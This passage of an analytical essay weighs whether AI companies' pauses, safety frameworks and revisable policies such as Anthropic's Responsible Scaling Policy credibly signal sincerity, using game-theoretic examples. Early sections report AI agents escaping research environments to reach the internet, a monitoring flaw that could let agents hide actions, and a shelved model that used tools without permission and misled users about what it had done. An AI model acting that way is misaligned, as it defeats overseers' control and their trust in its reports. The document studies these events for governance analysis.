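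OpenAI lost research time and wrote, without giving a figure, that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A pause costs less than one might estimate from the value of the idle chips, because staff can do other work and some of the computing power can be used to serve customers.

A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

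An insincere developer would very probably have paused too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which suggests how many could complain. Continuing without repairs would have risked lawsuits, action by the government whose websites the agents had visited, and harm to OpenAI's own systems.

The length of a training pause can reveal more than the decision to start one. Once a developer has fixed the faults most likely to get it sued, only concern for safety or for its reputation gives it a reason to wait longer. OpenAI would have sent a stronger signal by waiting for outsiders to check its repairs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal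 system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, and training had been running again for three weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November 2026, has a different weakness as a signal. Unlike OpenAI's September pause, which interrupted work under way, it postponed a training run that hadn't started, and outsiders can't easily tell when that run would otherwise have begun. If the chips were going to arrive late anyway, Anthropic gave up little by waiting. A company could make such a delay more informative by publishing its training schedule beforehand, or by letting the embedded evaluators it has promised to admit confirm the original date.

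### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI also dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which cites The New York Times. S2P Mag reports that the model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

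OpenAI's designers wanted a model that worked more independently and didn't give up easily, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In tests, the model tried to use a tool or service without permission. It was also more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it hadn't met the company's standard for staying within its authorised limits.

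OpenAI gave up an October launch and whatever customers would have paid for the improvement. It didn't lose all the work that went into the model, because it can train the same base further and build later models from it. It could also still offer the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only what the newer model would have added.

A company that didn't care about public safety could also have shelved this model. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work, and after the summer's incidents, a similar failure in a customer's systems would have been very expensive. The decision would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's sincerity if the model had been very useful to paying customers but dangerous to other people. Claude Mythos Preview was closer to that case, because hacking skill is useful to many customers.

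These episodes can be added together as evidence that a company is serious only if they are independent. If every sincere developer and eight in ten insincere ones would take each step, three independent steps would raise an outsider's estimate that a developer is sincere from 50% to 66%, compared with 56% for one step. But OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved release all followed the same run of escapes by its agents. A developer with selfish reasons for one of them probably had selfish reasons for all three, so together they should raise the estimate only a little above 56%.

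### When the prize is far larger than the cost

These examples involve weeks of delay and lost sales, but some developers believe the first company to build a much more capable AI could gain an enormous and lasting advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for states. In their scenario, the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten its adversaries' survival. It wants to convince them that it won't use the AI that way, because otherwise they might attack first.

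Sunk costs don't make a promise credible here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 10 points to a restrained state because it avoids a war. An aggressive state would also avoid the war, and could then exploit its lead for another 1,000 points. The restrained state would give up at most 10 points to be believed, and the aggressive state would gladly give up that much too. Spence's condition can't hold, because the state that shouldn't be trusted gains more from trust. Installment costs fail for the same reason if the state must bear them whatever it does.

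Tying hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 1,000 points. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might have no way to punish a state that had become so powerful. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and gets back only if it keeps its word. Escrow doesn't depend on voters' anger, but the assets would have to be worth more than the prize.

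A cost that looks huge today may look trivial to a state that has pulled far ahead, which they call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem: leaders and their aims can change, so a signal that was sincere when sent may be a poor guide to how the state will behave later. They are less pessimistic about cases where adversaries are unsure whether such a lead is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, because a modest signal may then be enough to keep them from attacking.

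Much of this also applies to companies. An insincere developer may gain more from being trusted than a sincere one, because light regulation lets it race ahead. Aims can also change. In February 2026, the company that had held back its first chatbot in 2022 dropped its pledge to pause.

The comparison between companies and states fails because a company that pulls ahead can still be punished. Even with the best model, it needs electricity, chips, customers and staff, and it has to obey courts. Governments can also increase the penalty as the stakes rise, which a state's adversaries may be unable to do. The power shift problem would apply in full only to a company whose AI had made it too powerful for its own government to punish, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that even a state could gain a decisive lead.

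It can still affect a company's decisions well before that, because companies act on what they believe about the prize. Suppose a company's leaders value winning the race at 10,000 points, and breaking a promise is sure to bring a penalty of 50 points. They will break it if they think doing so raises their chance of winning by more than 0.5 percentage points. If they come to value the prize at 100,000 points, any gain above 0.05 percentage points is enough. The penalty will fail to deter them even if they are quite wrong about the prize.

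A penalty that grows with the prize would work better. Suppose the company would forfeit 10% of its winnings for breaking its promise, and has a 20% chance of winning if it keeps it. Breaking the promise then benefits the company only if doing so raises its chance of winning above 22.2%, since 90% of 22.2% is about 20%. That threshold is the same whether the prize is worth 10,000 points or 100,000. The arrangement resembles Patell and Guest's escrow and has a similar weakness, because someone must be able to take the 10% from a company that has just won.

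## What a safety framework reveals once every developer has one

An insincere developer can easily publish a safety framework. The first frameworks may still have been informative, because most companies hadn't written one and a company that cared about safety was more likely to do so. What outsiders can learn from a framework depends on which other companies have one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much publishing a framework reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 developers are sincere, and that 80% of the sincere developers and 20% of the others publish a framework. Then 24 sincere developers and 14 others publish. An outsider who knows only that a developer has published should put the chance that it is sincere at 24 in 38, or about 63%. If the developer has not published, the chance is 6 in 62, or about 10%.

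If all 100 developers publish frameworks, the chance that a developer with one is sincere returns to 30%, the outsider's original estimate. The sincere developers' frameworks may be just as good as before, but outsiders can no longer identify these developers by checking who has one.

Not publishing a safety framework can stay informative for longer than publishing one. If every sincere developer publishes and 90% of the others do, publication raises the chance that a developer is sincere only from 30% to 32%, while a developer that hasn't published is certainly insincere.

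### From one company to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, which builds coding models, in July (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*). The 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish theirs before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more companies signed later.

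Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, the same number as in March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that still had no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

Governments then began to write frameworks into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, and those that don't can be fined. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code requires signatories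 to give the AI Office a framework.

Companies as different as Anthropic and Mistral agreed to the same text in Seoul, so signing no longer distinguished one developer from another. Publishing a framework lost most of its value as a signal around the Paris deadline, at least among large American developers. Before Seoul, a framework showed that a company had acted when few others had. By early 2025, it showed only that the company had written a document it had promised to write, and in California it now shows that the company is obeying the law.

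A missing framework is weaker evidence of insincerity than the invented numbers suggest. In June 2026, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still had no framework: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Three of the four are Chinese and work under different rules and official guidance, so their lack of a framework may have more to do with where they operate than with whether they are sincere.

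### Different conduct behind the same promise

Companies that have made identical promises can behave very differently. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on the eight 2023 White House commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself made public by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

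Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief would need to copy it. Their average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and her colleagues give the average as 22.9% in one place, but their scores for individual companies fit 17%.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produce either. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to depend on such judgements, but OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator.

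Some indicators have the same pooling problem as the promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, so the reporting doesn't help outsiders tell which companies are sincere. Agreements that gave a US government institute access to models for risk assessments are more informative, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had them, though all 16 companies had made the same commitment to share information.

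The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the higher scores are poor evidence that signing changed what those companies did.

Scorecards from 2026 also showed large differences. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D, although all five had published one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework, each got a D−, one step below xAI, so the experts evidently gave xAI little credit for having one.

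The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its overall grades reflect that. Its information-sharing category counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

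Testing the models themselves avoids some of this dependence on company reports. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. But a model's bad behaviour doesn't prove that its developer broke a promise, because the developer may never have promised in its framework to prevent that behaviour.

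### What the texts promise

Frameworks can still help outsiders tell developers apart if their contents differ. METR checked which common elements appeared in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
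| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine elements, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between the leading developers. It is also out of date for Anthropic, because METR used version 2.2 of the company's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0, from February 2026, and several later revisions.

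Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most of the frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, which a list of their elements would not show.

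An insincere developer can safely promise to act if a model poses a "severe" cyber risk, because it can later decide that the risk isn't severe. It takes a bigger chance if it promises to limit access to vetted customers when a model completes five out of ten listed attacks on a test network, because anyone who saw the test results could tell whether it had kept that promise. A sincere developer has less to fear from the precise promise, so making it is some evidence of sincerity. But a vague promise isn't strong evidence of insincerity, since a sincere developer may not yet know which test best measures the danger.

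Besides setting precise thresholds, a framework also needs to specify what the developer will do when one is crossed. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most other developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers nevertheless called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connected crossing one to a decision about release. METR had counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting release, so including an element in a framework doesn't show that it would work.

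Alaga and colleagues designed their grading rubric to separate these issues. Graders mark a framework from A to F on seven criteria, which cover whether it would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. A framework could get an A for the evidence behind its thresholds and an F for likely compliance, which is what the cheap-talk critique is mostly about.

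One of the criteria, feasibility, favours commitments that are weak signals. A company is more likely to keep an easy commitment, so easy commitments help its grade. But an insincere developer can keep them just as well as a sincere one, so outsiders learn little from seeing them kept. Compliance is also hard to grade from a public document. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveys, expert workshops or audits, but only auditors would see confidential information and speak to key staff.

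### Outside review and past conduct

Agreeing to an outside audit can itself be evidence of sincerity. Suppose 60% of sincere developers agree to one and the rest decline, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Suppose also that only 20% of insincere developers agree, because most have something to hide. Of the original 100 developers, 18 sincere and 14 insincere ones then agree, so a developer's agreement raises the chance that it is sincere from 30% to 56%.

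The audit has to be one that an insincere developer would want to avoid. If developers can choose a friendly auditor and edit the report, perhaps half of the insincere ones will agree to the audit, and the chance rises only to 34%. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It also considered outside testers less independent when the developer offered to pay them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

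Outside review is starting to spread as well. In *AI #197*, thezvi reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was now allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. If every developer lets evaluators in, their presence will reveal no more about a developer than having a safety framework does, though their findings still could.

A record of kept promises is informative about a developer's sincerity if some of those promises were hard to keep. Suppose 30% of developers are sincere and, when competitive pressure is low, 95% of them and 90% of the others would delay a release as promised. Seeing a developer delay then raises the chance that it is sincere from 30% to only 31%. If a rival is about to overtake them, perhaps 90% of sincere developers and 30% of the others would still delay, and the chance rises to 56%. A compliance report is therefore more useful if it describes what the company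 gave up to keep its commitments, and not just how many it met.

### The case for a practice everyone shares

A practice can be valuable even if it reveals nothing about who is sincere. Every new car has seat belts, so a buyer can't use them to find the manufacturer that cares most about safety, but they still save lives.

Suppose three of ten developers are sincere and would test their models for dangerous abilities anyway. Of the other seven, two would test even if nobody expected it, and five, including those two, would test if every developer had published a framework promising to. The frameworks then raise the number that test from five to eight, even though outsiders still put the chance that any given developer is sincere at 30%.

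Frameworks could have this effect in several ways. Alaga and colleagues expect poor public grades to lead some companies to improve their frameworks, and think that grading will also prepare regulators to judge frameworks once the law requires them. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company adopts a commitment, others find it harder to call that commitment impractical. By their scoring, a company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

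An official who still takes publication to mean a 63% chance that a developer is sincere, when the true figure has fallen back to 30%, will trust developers about twice as much as they deserve. If that trust leads the official to put off inspections or legislation, the shared practice of publishing frameworks could do more harm than good.

It is hard to tell how much frameworks have changed what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking after publishing a more detailed framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh despite having one. Neither change shows what the company would have done without a framework. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the companies would have done the same anyway.

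## Promises the promiser can rewrite

All twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in 2025 include a process for updating the text. Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks because methods for testing models change quickly, but they can also use this process to drop a promise just before keeping it becomes expensive.

A promise that the promiser can rewrite isn't a commitment by the standard in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and deterrence. To commit, the promiser must give up the freedom to do otherwise, in a way the other side can see.

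In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he will refuse. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept. The bet works because the buyer needs someone else's consent to cancel it. If he could cancel it by himself, the seller would ask for $17,000 and wait.

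Schelling made the related point that the right to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, lets a company make promises that other people will rely on.

### Bridges, clear lines and fixed orders

An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy knows it will fight. A company that publishes a safety framework can still back out, because it keeps its chips, its staff and its half-trained model and can use them as soon as it changes its mind. Backing out would be harder if it leased its training chips to someone else for the whole length of a pause.

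People can also stake their reputation on a line so clear that everyone would notice if they crossed it. In Schelling's example of poison gas, two armies can both recognise a rule of "no gas", but they would argue about how much, where and when if the rule were "some gas". Anthropic's original rule, to pause if safeguards fell behind, was fairly clear by this standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't lead to catastrophe, and acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. If nobody can tell whether a company has broken its promise, the company is unlikely to lose its reputation for breaking it.

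Another way to make a commitment is to act through an agent with fixed orders. A negotiator whose employer has forbidden him to go above a certain price, and who can't reach the employer for new orders, can't be talked into paying more. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about training and releasing models and interprets the policy. But the officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect part of the board, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Board approval makes changes somewhat harder, but an officer whose orders can change that quickly binds the company much less than the negotiator binds his employer.

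### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of the policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, it committed to "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

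The exception for rivals was narrow. As Williams and Freund quote it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, when AI could help with the defence.

Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0 (15 October 2024). Under the new version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. It kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but gave itself more room to judge when that promise applied. It did this by replacing tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from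 a threshold.

The next two revisions were smaller, but both came shortly before Anthropic had to meet its own requirements. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had replied to a critic by citing what appears to be the same promise as evidence that the conditions for a pause were clear.

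In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect later that month. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, so a few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may well be right, but a company that only wanted a standard that was easier to meet would have made the same change at the same time.

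### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, compared the old and new policies.

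| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are inadequate | Promised, with an exception for careless rivals | No general promise; delays only in specified competitive situations |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
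| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such duty |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | Not a category of its own | Added |
| Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones | None | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

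Anthropic also kept its internal channel for reporting violations and its yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. It didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had changed its starting point. It used to begin from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. Now it begins from weaker ones, which it strengthens if it has a clear lead or if rivals do the same. The change matters most when nobody knows how close the rivals are, because that uncertainty used to leave the pause commitment in place and now leaves Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

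The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The exemption in version 3.4 is wider, because Anthropic must hold back as the leader only if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop" such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Separately, it must delay if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it can't yet match.

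Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might pause even where the policy didn't require a pause. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 loosened the rule on access to the fully unredacted reports. Anthropic previously had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees.

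### The argument over what the policy had promised

Oliver Habryka, who heads a non-profit that runs an online forum on AI and reasoning, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. He was replying to a post defending version 3.0, and thezvi later quoted the comment. The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Habryka objects that Anthropic could untie itself at any time, and argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes.

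The critic's account of the conversations rests on his memory, but Hubinger's comments from 2023 are in writing. Hubinger told the critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and accused him of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Few readers in 2023 would have taken his comments so narrowly. Hubinger also said that people should now put less weight on the theory behind such policies.

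Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed the policy and asked others to learn from having been wrong about it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in defending it, though he also helped METR design the first policies of this kind before he joined. He notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if rivals made none. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

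Karnofsky also denies that a pause by one company was ever a core goal. He wanted to put pressure on developers to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to spread a common understanding of the risks. In an earlier paper, he described commitments under which a developer would delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready, but he also recommended escape clauses, so his position has been more consistent than the passage on delays alone suggests.

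Both men's main claims can be true. Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, and some of its staff talked as if it would never use that right to escape a pause. In terms of the three-step game, Anthropic received the goodwill that a promise with a heavy penalty earns, while keeping an easy way to avoid the penalty. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political situation would be by 2026. That explains why Anthropic changed its mind, but it doesn't help someone who took a job there because of the promise.

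Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later warmed to it, because they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still see losing the pause commitment as a drawback. It had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They were less worried than others because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. thezvi also preferred an open retreat to a quiet breach later, but still thinks Anthropic should face consequences for retreating.

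### Rules and discretion

Karnofsky is arguing for discretion, which means letting the company do what seems best when the time comes. The classic argument against discretion is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They showed that even a well-meaning government that understands the situation can end up worse off by always choosing the best policy for the present moment than by following a fixed rule.

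One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build houses. The government can say it won't pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best option, so the government will build the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. If the government truly couldn't pay for dams, people wouldn't build there and no dams would be needed.

An AI company can have the same problem with its own staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, its product teams must decide a year ahead whether to help build safeguards for a dangerous model. The teams, and so the company, lose 3 points if they help. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the company's leaders can release the model anyway, and the company loses 6 points in expected lawsuits and damage, or they can wait, and it loses 10.

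The leaders would get a better result if they gave up the power to waive the pause. When they have full discretion, the teams know they will release even without safeguards. The teams would lose only 1 point from such a release, so they don't build the safeguards, and the company loses 6. If the leaders couldn't waive the pause, the teams would lose 5 points from the delay unless they built the safeguards. They would build them, and the company would lose only 3.

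A rule can also do worse than discretion. If the teams try to build the safeguards and fail, the company loses 3 points on the attempt and 10 on waiting. With these numbers, the rule is better for the company only if the chance of failure is below 30%. Karnofsky thought failure very likely at the next safety level. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

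These figures count only the company's losses. If a release without safeguards would also lose the public 10 points, the total loss is 16, which is more than the 13 points lost through a failed attempt followed by a wait. The rule is then better overall even if the safeguards are sure to fail. So dropping the rule can be wrong even when a pause would be bad for the company. Anthropic replies that a pause could also harm the public, because less careful developers would take the lead. Whether that would happen depends on what rivals would do.

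Karnofsky also argues that the old rule distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced a pause or a slowdown. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

A serious drawback of binding promises is that a stricter promise about actions can make a company's statements about danger less trustworthy. In the earlier model of a developer reporting danger, reports stop carrying information once the developer wants a response at least 0.25 below the one the public wants. If a report of "high" triggers a very expensive pause, the gap may well become that wide.

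In November 2026 Anthropic declared in a share prospectus that it had met a threshold of this kind (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold, for AI-assisted research, concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. A day earlier, it had reported in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

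Karnofsky says that crossing a similar threshold under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic's willingness to declare the crossing fits his view that milder consequences lead to more honest reports. But a company also has strong legal reasons not to hide important facts from investors, so the share offering may explain the declaration better than the new policy does.

An outside tester would address Karnofsky's complaint without removing the pause. If someone with no stake in the company decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, pressure on the company's own staff would matter much less.

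### What an escape clause should cost

In a 1992 paper, Susanne Lohmann looked for a middle way between rules and discretion in monetary policy. In her model, a government hands control of inflation to a central bank but keeps the right to overrule the bank at a cost. If the cost is well chosen, the government tolerates decisions it mildly dislikes and would overrule the bank only after an extreme shock. The bank knows this, so it gives way in extreme cases before the government has to act.

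A safety promise could have an exit that works the same way. In the three-step game, the careless developer loses 10 points by holding back in a close race but values holding back at 3, so it ends up 7 points worse off. Suppose that in rare emergencies, holding back would instead leave it 37 points worse off and protect nobody.

If there is no penalty for invoking the escape clause, the developer will use it in an ordinary close race as well as in an emergency. If the penalty is 50 points, the developer won't use it even when it should. Any penalty between 7 and 37 points limits the clause to emergencies. Outsiders don't need to recognise an emergency, because a developer in an ordinary race would lose more from the penalty than it would gain by invoking the clause.

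Using such a clause could hurt the developer because of what it has to admit. METR suggested in 2023 that a company doing so should tell its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to lobby for regulation if it used the exception, which would have taken money and political effort.

OpenAI added its own escape clause when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. Under the clause, it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

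Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger more easily than the one in Anthropic's second version, because they can see a release, while only insiders may know that a rival is about to cross a threshold. The public acknowledgement should also hurt OpenAI somewhat. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the extra risk is meaningful. If every developer had a similar clause, one careless release could let them all loosen their promises at once.

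A large penalty for using an escape clause is no use if the developer faces a smaller one for rewriting the policy. Suppose it would lose 20 points by using the clause and 5 by amending the text. In an ordinary close race, it would lose 7 points by holding back, so it amends the text. The clause can then never make a developer give up more than 5 points, however demanding its conditions.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of invoking the escape clause in it. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the clause, but he thought that would have left staff with two incompatible plans to work from and taught rivals that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. Rivals could learn much the same from an early rewrite, but it at least gave people time to object before Anthropic released a model the old rule would have stopped.

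### Making a revisable promise credible

Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules take effect only after a delay, such as two years, so that politicians couldn't use them to solve the problem of the moment. A safety framework could also require a notice period, but only for changes that weaken it. With six months' notice, the exclusion of insiders that Anthropic adopted on 14 May 2025 wouldn't have taken effect until November, so the earlier standard would still have applied when the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards that May.

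The notice period for changing a promise must be longer than the time during which the company could gain by breaking it. If a company could gain from an early release only during the next three months, it can't profit from a rewrite that takes six months to take effect. The notice period must also apply to changes in the notice period itself, or the company will shorten that first. The drawback of long notice is that a company that discovers a mistake has to live with it for longer, which matters in a field where Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months. An escape clause that is expensive to use would help with the worst mistakes.

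A company should also state its triggers so that outsiders can check them, and say what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, which gives it more freedom if it doesn't know how close its rivals are. The promise would bind it much more if it had to delay unless it could show that a rival was close. The company would then have a reason to gather and publish that evidence.

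Anthropic's Trust could act as the third person in Schelling's bet. The Trust has to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but Anthropic only has to consult it about changes to the policy. If weakening the policy also required the Trust's approval, the company's executives and board could no longer release themselves from a promise. thezvi doubts that the Trust deserves much confidence, given who sits on it and what Anthropic has done before. Requiring its approval would also do little to bind the company if the trustees always agreed.

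Good records make revisions easier to judge. Anthropic lists the changes in each new version of its policy and keeps old Roadmap goals online. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal system that could match all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported meeting it on 6 October 2026. Readers can use the original wording to check that the company didn't lower the goal before claiming success, but they have to trust its comparison of the system with the bug bounties.

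### Would the company have paused anyway?

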